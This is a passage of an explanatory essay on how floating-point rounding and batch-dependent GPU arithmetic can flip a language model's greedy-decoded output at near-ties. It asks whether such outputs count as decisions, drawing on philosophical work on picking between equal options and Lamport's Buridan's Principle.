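# Whether a language model makes a decision when rounding noise can change its answer

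## How a language model arrives at a word, and what "decide" could mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. A selection rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents all work this way, and people describe their output with verbs normally used for humans, saying that the model refused, chose option B or decided to call a tool.

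Computers calculate the scores with limited precision, rounding nearly every intermediate result. The rounding usually makes no visible difference, but when two possible next words have almost equal scores, an error in the last digit can determine which one appears. Everything written afterwards builds on that word, so the same request can produce two different answers. Whether the model decided on its answer depends partly on where the rounding enters and how much it can change, and partly on what we mean by "decide".

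### From text to a token

A tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a fixed number in the model's vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, and nearly all the computation after that is multiplication and addition. The model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, and its *weights* are the numbers that training has already fixed.

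Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks built as a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps one running list of activations, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads this list and adds something to it. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, write the step as

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + F_\ell(h^{(\ell-1)})$$

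where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the layer's own contribution. Part of that contribution is *attention*, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text; the rest transforms the numbers at the position itself. TinyLlama-1.1B, the small open model on which Du and his co-authors made most of their measurements, has 22 layers, 2,048 numbers in the stream at each position and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

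After the last layer, an output matrix $W$ with one row per vocabulary token turns the final stream into scores, $z = W h^{(L)}$. The score $z_i$ of a candidate token is its *logit*. In TinyLlama each logit is a sum of 2,048 products, and long sums of this kind are where rounding errors collect. A function called softmax then converts the logits to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

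$T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) starts its analysis from this property.

Two common methods turn the probabilities into a token. *Sampling* draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so repeated runs differ by design; this variation is called *sampling noise*. *Greedy decoding*, which engineers also call temperature 0, always takes the token with the highest logit. If two words have probabilities of 51% and 49%, sampling produces the second in about half of all runs and greedy decoding never does. With exact arithmetic, greedy decoding would return the same text for the same prompt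 every time.

### Rounding, and the order of addition

Computers use floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example using a decimal format with three digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but this format stores it as 1250.

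Because the loss depends on what meets what, the order of a sum can change its result. The same article gives an extreme case, with 1e20 standing for a one followed by twenty zeros:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when it is added to a number so large that neighbouring representable values are thousands apart. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added. More ordinary numbers produce smaller errors of the same kind. When Thinking Machines Lab added four numbers and their four negatives in 10,000 random orders, the total, which should be zero, took 102 different values, all within about a ten-quadrillionth of zero.

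*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format widely used to run language models. The next number above 1.0 that bfloat16 can represent is about 1.0078. If the two small terms are added first, they make 0.0043, slightly more than half that step, and the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1.0 comes second, each small term is less than half a step and is lost to rounding, so the total is 1.0. The 32-bit format FP32 gives the same answer for both orders here, but order can still change its result in other sums, such as 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2.

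A model performs billions of such operations for each token. *Rounding noise* is the small differences in computed values that come from limited precision and the order of operations. A server that handles many requests together adds the products in an order that depends on how many it is handling, so identical requests can have different errors. The word "noise" is slightly misleading, because the errors repeat exactly for a given arrangement of the computation. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) prefer to think of a small set of arithmetic paths. They found identical statistics for groups of 16, 32 and 64 requests, as expected if all three followed the same path. The variation seems random only to a user who cannot see which path the server took.

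### A tie in bfloat16

Bfloat16 has seven fraction bits, so it divides the interval between one power of two and the next into 128 equal steps. Between 16 and 32 the steps are 16/128 = 0.125 wide. They double to 0.25 between 32 and 64, and halve to 0.0625 between 8 and 16.

Suppose a model must answer a question with "Yes" or "No". The exact logits are 20.01 for "Yes" and 20.05 for "No", and no other token comes close. The gap of 0.04 gives them probabilities of about 49% and 51%. The representable values on either side of both logits are 20.0 and 20.125. Both logits are below the midpoint of 20.0625, so both round to 20.0, and the two tokens tie under greedy decoding.

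The model must still output a word, so a convention breaks the tie. PyTorch's *torch.argmax*, which finds the index of the largest entry in a list, returns the first index when several entries tie for the maximum, according to its documentation. If "Yes" has the lower number in the vocabulary, "Yes" appears, even though its exact score was lower. The convention has varied between versions. In a thread on PyTorch's forum, *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of version 1.6.0 reported that the function returned the last of four equal entries, and a reply said version 1.7 fixed this.

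In exact arithmetic, subtracting 19 from every logit in this example would not change any probability. The two candidates' logits would then be 1.01 and 1.05, where bfloat16 values are about 0.008 apart, so they would round to different values, with "No" ahead. The tie therefore depends on an offset shared by all the logits, even though that offset does not affect the exact probabilities.

Rounding two finished logits can make them equal but cannot reverse their order. A reversal requires earlier errors that differ between the candidates. Many systems hold the logits at higher precision than the rest of the model; Yuan and colleagues mention the practice of running softmax in FP32 while the weights stay in 16 bits. The extra precision cannot restore information already lost in the earlier 16-bit multiplications. If the output layer also runs in FP32, exact ties become rare, and the noise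 enters through the residual stream instead.

Du and colleagues separated the two routes. They gave TinyLlama 100 grade-school mathematics problems under greedy decoding, once in BF16 and once in FP16, another 16-bit format with finer steps, and 59 of the answers diverged. In 30 of those 59, the top two BF16 logits were exactly equal at the first differing token. The researchers then recomputed the output layer in FP32 whenever the top two logits differed by less than 0.001. This recomputation triggered on 30 prompts and brought 22 of them into agreement. In the other 29 diverging cases, the gap was wider and the two runs had drifted apart before the output layer, so recomputing that layer could not fix them. Running everything in FP32 made all 100 pairs agree.

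Yuan and colleagues also report a near-tie from a real model. In one run, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run of the same question, under a different system configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first two percentages imply a logit gap of 0.125, which is one bfloat16 step if the logits lay between 16 and 32. A single rounding step therefore seems to account for the difference between a lead of almost six percentage points and a near-tie.

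### How wide a margin is safe

The *margin* is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. If rounding noise moves no logit by more than $d$, it can lower the highest by $d$ and raise the second-highest by $d$, shrinking the margin by at most $2d$. The highest logit therefore stays highest if the margin exceeds $2d$. In the example above, rounding to the nearest step moves a logit by up to 0.0625, so it could not have changed the answer if the margin had been above 0.125. The actual margin was 0.04.

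A case below the line is a *near-tie*, and a change of output caused only by noise or another small perturbation is a *flip*. A near-tie does not always flip. Du and colleagues state that a rival overtakes the leader only if the noise raises the rival's logit, relative to the leader's, by more than the gap between them. Noise that raises both by the same amount does not change their order. The constant $d$ is also hard to determine for a large model, since the largest error among 32,000 logits seldom falls on the leader or the rival. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) therefore uses $2d$ only as a starting point and finds the working threshold by trial.

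Measurements fit the condition well. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same texts alone and in groups of 32, and compared 32,640 next-token predictions. In an FP16 run, 62 predictions flipped. All 62 had margins below 0.05, a band that held 1,405 predictions, so even there more than 95% kept their winner. They then repeated the comparison in three formats on one type of processor:

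| Format | Bits for the fraction | Smallest change seen in the margin | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |

The 0.0625 is the bfloat16 step for numbers between 8 and 16, half the step in the worked example. The flip counts also roughly match theory. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) proves that if independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to each logit, the share of flips for small $\sigma$ is about $\rho(0)\,\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, where $\rho(0)$ measures how densely the model's margins cluster around zero. Eight times the noise should then give eight times the flips. Going from FP16 to BF16, which makes the rounding steps eight times larger, gave about seven times as many. Real rounding errors are neither Gaussian nor independent, so the close match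 may be partly luck.

Chu and colleagues counted flips in larger models only up to the first divergence in each answer, so that later differences would not inflate the rate. Across five open models and three benchmarks, between 0.3% and 1.3% of steps flipped. The replacement token was always among the top three candidates in the Llama and Qwen models, but the spread was wider in a distilled reasoning model. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of flipping, a 200-token answer would contain at least one flip about 63% of the time.

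The steps that flip differ from those that hold far more in their margin than in their amount of noise. Du and colleagues traced the error through all 22 layers of TinyLlama and found it no larger in the prompts that diverged than in those that agreed, while the median margin in the agreeing group was about 5.9.

A stricter version of the margin condition appears in work on image classifiers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found inputs for which a formally verified checker had guaranteed a stable classification, but the network switched class when run on a computer. The guarantee held for the network as a mathematical function with exact arithmetic. Murray's corrected test subtracts an error allowance from the margin for each of the two computations it compares. A language model's program can differ from its mathematical function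 in the same way. In the worked example, the program that ran produced the "Yes", while the 49% and 51% are the function's exact values.

### Four senses of "decision"

In one sense, a system decides when its output depends on whether some quantity crosses a threshold. A thermostat decides in this sense, and so does greedy decoding, where the threshold is the point at which two logits are equal. The "decision flips" in the title of *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* are changes of this sort, in which a different token has the highest logit.

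A decision can also be an internal state of commitment that forms before the output and determines it. A person who has made up her mind but not yet spoken is in such a state. In a model, this state would have to be a pattern of activations that fixes the answer before the token is produced and keeps it fixed under small disturbances.

In a third sense, a decision is a selection made for reasons. The agent takes an option because something counts in its favour, and would have taken another if the reasons had been different. Philosophers contrast this kind of choosing with picking, where someone takes one of two options but is indifferent between them.

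Finally, a decision can be an act that fits a disposition, a tendency to act in certain ways across a range of circumstances. Someone who always returns lost wallets decides to return this one even if she never thinks it over. A single output is weak evidence that a model has decided in this sense, so one has to look at what it does across many prompts, wordings and runs.

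## One prompt sent 1,000 times, with 80 different answers

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open language model from Alibaba. The temperature was 0, so sampling added no randomness, and each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

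All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, ending in "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They split at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is a borough of New York City. Those 8 answers can include at most 8 of the 80 versions, so at least 72 versions came from later splits among the answers that said Queens.

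### From server load to a different word

Large models run on GPUs, chips with many cores that calculate at the same time. This parallel calculation does not normally cause the different answers, though it is a popular explanation for them. It could if each core added its share to a running total as soon as it finished, because the order of addition would then depend on which core finished first. But the computation that produces a model's logits normally contains no sum of this kind. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result matched to the last bit. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests therefore returns exactly the same outputs.

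But the set of requests keeps changing, and the company traces the different answers to that:

1. A server processes waiting requests together, because a GPU works more efficiently that way. The number it processes at once is the *batch size*, which rises and falls with the load.
2. A *kernel* is a small GPU program for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch some cores would stand idle, so the kernel cuts each long sum into parts, spreads them over the cores and adds the partial sums at the end.
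3. Cutting up a sum changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so the logits come out slightly different.
4. At most positions the margin is far too wide for this to matter. At a near-tie, the other token can win.
5. The winning token becomes part of the text from which the model computes every later token.

After the fifth step, the two runs continue from different texts, so their differences are no longer confined to the last digits of the numbers they compute. Du and colleagues saw this in TinyLlama when they changed the number format. Of the 59 answers that diverged, 24 differed in length, one by 236 tokens, even with a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

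Changing the batch does not always change the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B received one prompt by itself, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. Only the batch of 8 produced a different text, starting at token 58. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the length of the text also matters. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed more than half of the margins of their small Qwen model, while a batch of 32 changed none. With 512 tokens, none of these batch sizes changed any margins, so a test at only that length would have missed the rounding noise.

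*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers can diverge even when requests are sent one at a time, so that nothing else shares the batch. The cause was prefix caching, in which a server keeps its computations for the opening of a text and reuses them when the same opening returns. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) give an example: a server groups its sums differently when it reads 100 tokens and then generates 50 than when it reads all 150 together.

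Researchers knew about such numerical deviations before they became visible in chatbots. In 2023, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme ran image classifiers on 75 hardware platforms and got up to 26 different sets of output probabilities from one model and one image (*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*). The label rarely changed. An image classifier selects only one label, but a language model selects hundreds of tokens per answer and feeds each one back into its input, so a small error has many more chances to change the result.

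### Kernels that ignore the batch

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation with *batch-invariant* kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the company used one fixed configuration for all batches, which was about 20% slower than the standard library. Attention was harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens and have to be split into parts for long texts. A standard kernel chooses the number of parts to suit the available cores, so it might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of a part instead, so it always splits those tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

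With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard server took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce that slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output can force a whole batch through the slow kernels and cut its throughput by 56%. It proposes generating with the fast kernels, then recomputing the tokens in a fixed order and rolling back any that differ. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes so ordinary kernels always perform the same operations, and claims 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix only the few values through which the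 batch affects which kernel is chosen. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. If those figures hold elsewhere, operators who leave the variation in place save roughly 4% to 15% of the time per token.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty changed the weights instead of the server. They fine-tuned small models with a penalty on any margin narrower than twice the measured noise. On grade-school mathematics problems, flips fell by 35%, the share of answers that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The penalty widens the margin of whichever token is already ahead, right or wrong. An earlier version favoured the correct token and made the problem worse, because it raised low-ranked tokens until they nearly tied with the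 top one.

### Twelve set-ups, three number formats

Three months before the Feynman experiment, Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences can change a test score. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems under greedy decoding. They tested each model in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, and repeated every test in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, whose accuracy varied the most. The two spreads are standard deviations across the 12 set-ups. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 easier ones.

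| Format | Spread of accuracy, AIME'24 | Spread of answer length, AIME'24 | MATH500 problems with diverging answers | Average position of first divergence, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 99.6% | token 65 |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens | 86.0% | token 395 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 5.8% | token 1,826 |

The article's abstract describes the top-left number as up to 9% variation in accuracy. Because this number is a standard deviation, the gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger. But each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers could produce a standard deviation of that size. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning, had a spread of only 1.71 points in accuracy and 211 tokens in response length on the same problems. The contrast in length is partly due to the token limits, which were 32,768 for the reasoning models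 and 2,048 for the others.

Yuan and colleagues also found more near-ties in the reasoning models, where the gap in probability between the top two tokens was often minimal. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) measures the distribution of margins, using noise that arises when a server checks several drafted tokens at once. Across 18,689 positions, the median margin was 3.12 logits. The margin was 0.25 or less at 8.1% of positions, and these accounted for 295 of the 296 observed divergences. Exact BF16 ties made up 1.5% of positions and 39.2% of divergences.

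This distribution explains why FP32 helps so much. Its steps are 65,536 times finer than BF16's, so its rounding errors can reverse only extremely narrow margins, which very few positions have. FP32 does not remove the variation entirely. The article gives two figures for MATH500, 2.2% in its main text and 5.8% in its appendix. Of the hardest programming problems, 24% still had diverging answers in FP32, though the first difference came after about 5,800 tokens on average instead of 44. Full FP32 also doubles memory use and running time. The researchers therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication, using 34% less memory than full FP32.

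The 12 set-ups varied both hardware and batch size, while Xin and colleagues varied only the load. They gave a standard SGLang server 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, first 8 at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. So on easy problems, most changes affect only the wording, and the changes to answers roughly cancel out in the total score. The much larger swings on AIME'24 came from harder problems, longer answers and a very small test.

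### Whose chance is it?

Xin and colleagues write a request's output as

$$y = F(x, s;\, M, D, T;\, B)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $s$ is the random seed, which greedy decoding does not use. $M$ is the model's code and weights, $D$ is the hardware and software that run it, and $T$ is the settings fixed in advance. $B$ is the state of the batch, including the other requests, this request's place among them and any reused cache. Together, these determine $y$. A user controls $x$ but cannot see $B$. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be deterministic for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in.

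So the variation is chance only from the user's standpoint. An operator who had recorded the batches could recreate one that led to "New York City" and get that answer every time, whereas nobody can replay a human choice this way. A coin toss is also fixed by the throw, and we still call it chance. The word is fine here too, as long as it is clear that the odds of 992 to 8 in the Feynman experiment describe the traffic on a server, much as a coin's odds describe the way people throw coins.

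The split of 992 to 8 indicates that the margin at token 103 was very small, but it does not measure how strongly the model favoured one continuation. If the company had sampled at temperature 1, the same split would suggest that the model gave "Queens" a probability of about 99%. Under greedy decoding, it is compatible with probabilities of 50.01% and 49.99% on a server that rarely formed the kind of batch that reverses their order. On a busier day the counts might have been quite different, with no change in the model.

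The flip also had a cause unrelated to Feynman. The kernels' results depend on the size and shape of the batch, but normally not on the content of other people's requests. Xin and colleagues mention one exception, an 8-bit format whose scaling factors span the whole batch. If a decision is a selection made for reasons, the prompt may have supplied reasons for naming a birthplace, but none for the difference between the 992 answers and the 8.

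All this depends on kernels that repeat exactly, and not all software has them. Schlögl and colleagues tested image-classification software on GPUs. Just before the first run, the software timed several algorithms and kept the fastest. Small delays in the machine could change which algorithm it kept, and 33 runs of one model on one GPU gave four different results. Recording the inputs would not have been enough to reproduce those results.

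### Which computation is the model?

Calling a flip an error requires a correct output to compare it with. The obvious candidate is the output the weights would produce under exact arithmetic, without rounding. On this view, the model is a mathematical function. Two exact logits are almost never equal, so nearly every near-tie has one correct token, and a run that outputs the other is wrong. Either the 992 answers or the 8 were therefore wrong at token 103. The majority is not necessarily correct, because batches that follow the same arithmetic path repeat the same rounding error. A run in FP32 would be better evidence than the majority, and Du and colleagues use FP32 as their reference.

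But an error in this sense need not make an answer worse. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a small reasoning model on AIME'24, sampling 32 answers per question. It scored 29.9 in BF16, 30.9 in FP16 and 28.4 in FP32, and on a second set of problems the three scores were less than one point apart. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on 100 problems in both 16-bit formats, the model answered 9 correctly only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. The exact function does not seem more likely to give the better answer.

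It is also unclear which weights should go into the exact calculation. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examines reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and a training program adjusts its weights according to a reward. The training program keeps the weights in FP32 and sends a copy rounded to BF16 to the server that generates the answers. Most adjustments are smaller than half the gap between neighboring BF16 values, so rounding erases them and the served copy lags 50 to 150 training steps behind. The saved FP32 weights can score 12 to 50 points below the BF16 copy. An exact calculation with the FP32 weights would then describe a different model from the one that generated the answers.

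Perhaps the arithmetic used in training is part of the model. The weights were tuned to work well under that arithmetic, and Qi and colleagues point out that they may not be the best weights for the program that serves users. A flip would then count as an error whenever the server's result differs from what the training program would have computed. The mismatch can also affect training. Xin and colleagues repeated a BF16 training recipe known to be unstable, and with standard software the reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436. When the trainer and the server agreed bit for bit, it rose to 0.843.

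But training seldom uses a single computation. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the text and another calculates the adjustments to the model. In a separate test by Xin and colleagues, standard versions of the two programs assigned bit-identical probabilities to between 1.0% and 47.7% of the tokens. If the training software resolves a near-tie differently from one program or batch to the next, we can't use it to determine which resolution was correct. We can do that only where engineers have already fixed the order of addition in both programs.

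The remaining candidate for what counts as the model is the deployed system, including its weights, kernels, hardware and server. Under this definition, a flipped answer is not an error, because "Queens" and "New York City" are both the system's own output, each computed correctly for its batch. This matches ordinary practice, since users complain about the text a running system produces, and benchmarks score that text. But it makes other people's requests part of the input, so the 1,000 runs did not all have the same input even though their prompts were identical. The same weights running on two kinds of GPU would also count as two models.

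Batch-invariant kernels give one repeatable answer to a prompt, but it can't be taken as the model's definitive answer, because two deterministic systems with the same weights can answer differently. Xin and colleagues used one group of settings for light load and others for heavier load. Each was repeatable, but the light-load settings could produce different text from the others because they split the attention sums.

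Where the margin is wide, the candidates agree and the dispute has no practical effect. For near-ties, it is probably most defensible to credit the weights only with what every reasonable implementation would produce, and the deployed system with the rest. "Reasonable" is vague, but BF16 with any order of addition surely qualifies, while heavy compression of the weights arguably creates a different model. On this reading, the weights determined the birth date the model gave for Feynman, and the batch determined whether the next words named the borough or the city. For the 33 mathematics problems on which Qwen's answer changed with the load, the weights did not determine even the final number.

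## Human choices between equal options

People also have to choose between equal options, and usually nobody doubts that they have chosen. A shopper takes one of two identical soup cans, though she could not explain why she left the other. Philosophers have argued about such choices since antiquity, and neuroscientists have recorded the brain activity just before them. If a person's choice between equal options can be a decision even when noise settles it, a language model's choice between nearly equal options might be one too, provided the two cases are alike in the respects that matter.

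### The donkey and the soup cans

In the puzzle known as Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey stands exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The puzzle is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher, although it doesn't appear in his writings. Buridan held that the will cannot choose between two courses it judges equal, and later writers used the donkey to mock him. The Persian theologian al-Ghazali had already described a man choosing between two equally tempting dates. He thought the man would obviously take one, and concluded that people can differentiate between similar things. Leibniz disagreed, arguing that there is always a stronger reason for one option, even if it consists of perceptions too faint for the person to notice.

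In their 1977 essay *Picking and Choosing*, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of selection *picking*. People pick when they take one of several options between which they are indifferent, and *choose* when they take an option because they prefer it. The essay's standard case is a supermarket shopper who wants a can of soup. Any can in the row would do, but she has to take a particular one.

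The argument that people can pick between equal options starts from how common such ties are. Ullmann-Margalit calls picking pervasive and thinks commercial societies would be much harder to navigate if people tried to choose every time. Shoppers faced with equally good cans of soup do take one, so anyone who denies that they pick must find a hidden preference behind each selection.

Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, examines several ways of finding a reason to prefer one can over another. The cans may differ by a fraction of a gram, but this gives no reason to a shopper who neither knows nor cares about such small differences. An experimenter could tell her the weights to more and more decimal places, but the tie would return as soon as the figures matched or she stopped caring. The political theorist Jon Elster suggested that something like visual prominence determines which can she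 takes, perhaps because one catches the light. Champagne replies that such a cause would turn picking into choosing, and he prefers to credit people with a separate, non-rational power to pick.

His reply seems to confuse causes with reasons. The light may draw the shopper's hand to the left without giving her a reason to prefer that can, and she would be just as happy with the one in the shade. She is still picking, because the definition concerns her preferences and allows anything to move her hand. Picking needs no special power, and a random fluctuation in her nervous system could move her hand as well as the light could.

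Her reasons explain why she took soup rather than beans, but not why she took this can, since they apply equally to every can in the row. Tossing a coin would not help, because she would first have to pick a can to assign to heads. Elster also proposed treating the tied options as one. Someone who is indifferent between a red and a blue umbrella but prefers both to a raincoat has a definite preference for "an umbrella". Champagne is right that this grouping leaves the choice of colour unexplained. He also objects that one could just as well group umbrellas and raincoats as things that keep off the rain, but this objection is weak because the person prefers umbrellas to raincoats and is indifferent between red and blue.

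### No preference, for two different reasons

A person may lack a preference between two options because she judges them equally good, which is *indifference*, or because she has no judgment about their relative value, which is *incomparability*. A shopper choosing between two identical cans is indifferent, while a career in law and a career in music may be incomparable. A small improvement to one option distinguishes the two cases. The shopper will take whichever can comes with a dollar, but the person choosing between careers will still have no preference if the law firm adds a dollar to its salary offer.

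Danan showed in *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) that people who always randomize between incomparable options can lose money through a chain of such decisions, even though tossing a coin seems a natural way out of both situations. To see how this could happen, suppose Ana cannot compare a painting with a piano, and adding or subtracting a dollar would not change that.

1. Ana owns the painting and a dollar. A dealer offers the piano in exchange for both. She tosses a coin and accepts.
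2. The dealer now offers the painting, without the dollar, in exchange for the piano. She tosses again and accepts.
3. Ana has the painting she started with, and the dealer has her dollar.

Two tosses produce this result a quarter of the time, and a dealer who repeats each offer until Ana accepts will get the dollar almost every time. If Ana had been indifferent between the painting and the piano, she would have refused the first offer, because she would have preferred the painting with a dollar to the piano. Danan found that deliberately choosing one of the incomparable options avoids the loss, so the dealer gets nothing if Ana settles on the painting.

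A language model's scores for words, called logits, are always comparable because they are numbers. One is higher or they are equal, and raising one by more than the rounding noise always breaks a near-tie. The options that the words stand for may not be comparable, though. A near-tie between "law" and "music" in career advice could have the same logits as a near-tie between "big" and "large". If a model advised Ana, and rounding happened to settle each of its answers in the dealer's favour, its advice could cost her the dollar just as the coin did.

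Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser thought that people pick in important matters as well as trivial ones. A traveller may reasonably pick a hotel to save the effort of comparing them, even if a comparison would have revealed a reason to prefer one. They also held that we can only pick our basic values, if we select them at all. In the later essay *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit argued that standard decision theory works mainly for medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. The very big ones transform the person who makes them. A tie in such a decision is more likely to reflect incomparability than indifference, so the soup-can example is a poor guide to it.

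### Why a computer does not starve

Buridan's donkey has no reason to prefer either pile of hay, and it also runs out of time to choose. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed that the time problem arises however the donkey decides. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) states that nothing can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if the input can vary continuously, and it applies this principle to animals, drivers and circuits.

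Put the bales at positions 0 and 1, and let $A_t(x)$ be the donkey's position at time $t$ if it started at $x$. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so

$$A_t(0) = 0, \qquad A_t(1) = 1$$

Lamport assumes that the donkey's position at time $t$, $A_t(x)$, depends continuously on its starting position $x$. As $x$ runs from 0 to 1, $A_t(x)$ must therefore take every value between $A_t(0)$ and $A_t(1)$, so some starting positions leave the donkey between the bales at time $t$. This holds for any $t$, including times long enough for the donkey to starve.

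Suppose the bales are two metres apart and the donkey drifts towards the nearer one, doubling its distance from the midpoint every second. It arrives after about ten seconds if it starts one millimetre off centre, and after about twenty if it starts a thousandth of a millimetre off centre. No time limit is long enough for every starting position, but positions that need a very long time are extremely rare.

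Lamport argues that random noise, such as a gust of wind, does not guarantee that the donkey will escape the balance point, because noise is as likely to keep it balanced as to unbalance it. Noise prevents anyone from starving a donkey on purpose, but one could still starve by accident. Real donkeys survive because the dangerous range of positions is tiny and starvation takes days. A driver at a railway crossing has only seconds to decide whether to cross ahead of the train, and Lamport considers it an open question whether such indecision causes real accidents.

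Computer engineers met the problem in circuits that check whether an outside device has sent a signal. Suppose 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes". If the signal arrives just as the circuit checks, the voltage may be 2.5, and one part of the machine may read it as "no" while another reads it as "yes". The computer could respond now or one instruction later with little difference, but it must do one or the other. The usual remedy is to wait slightly longer before using the result, because the probability that the circuit still has not settled falls exponentially with time.

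Most steps inside a computer avoid the problem because their inputs are already discrete. A stored bit has a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the machine does not read it while it is changing. In greedy decoding, each logit is a fixed pattern of 16 or 32 bits by the time the program compares it with another, so the comparison takes the same few steps whether the margin is large, small or zero. When rounding to bfloat16 made "Yes" and "No" tie, the program still produced "Yes" without delay.

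A continuous input from outside the model can still affect its answer. Lamport says his problem returns when a computer converts analogue input such as video, and when it receives signals that are not synchronized with its clock. Requests reach a server at arbitrary moments, and the server must assign each one to a batch. If someone else's request arrived microseconds earlier or later, the answer could, in principle, change from "Queens" to "New York City". The hardware resolves the timing before the model computes anything, so a close call in timing does not prolong the model's own computation.

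People hesitate between equal options. Lamport mentions two psychological models of reaction time in which decision time grows without limit as the stimulus approaches the point where the correct answer changes. A slow response is therefore some evidence that a person was near a tie, whereas the time a language model takes to produce one token doesn't indicate how close its top two tokens were.

### Drifting to a threshold

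Much of the brain research on arbitrary selection concerns the *readiness potential*, a scalp voltage over the brain's movement areas that slowly becomes more negative before a person makes a spontaneous movement. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and his colleagues reported that it begins before the moment when people say they decided to move, and many readers interpreted it as an unconscious decision.

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed another explanation in 2012, the *stochastic accumulator model*. A quantity $x$ starts at zero, and the person moves when it reaches a threshold. In each short interval $\Delta t$ it changes by

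$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + \text{noise}$$

The constant $I$ is a steady push that represents the instruction to move at some point. The term $kx$ is a leak that grows with $x$. Without noise, $x$ would level off at $I/k$, where the push and leak cancel. In the 2012 version, this level is below the threshold, so $x$ needs a random fluctuation to reach the threshold, and the moment of movement varies from trial to trial.

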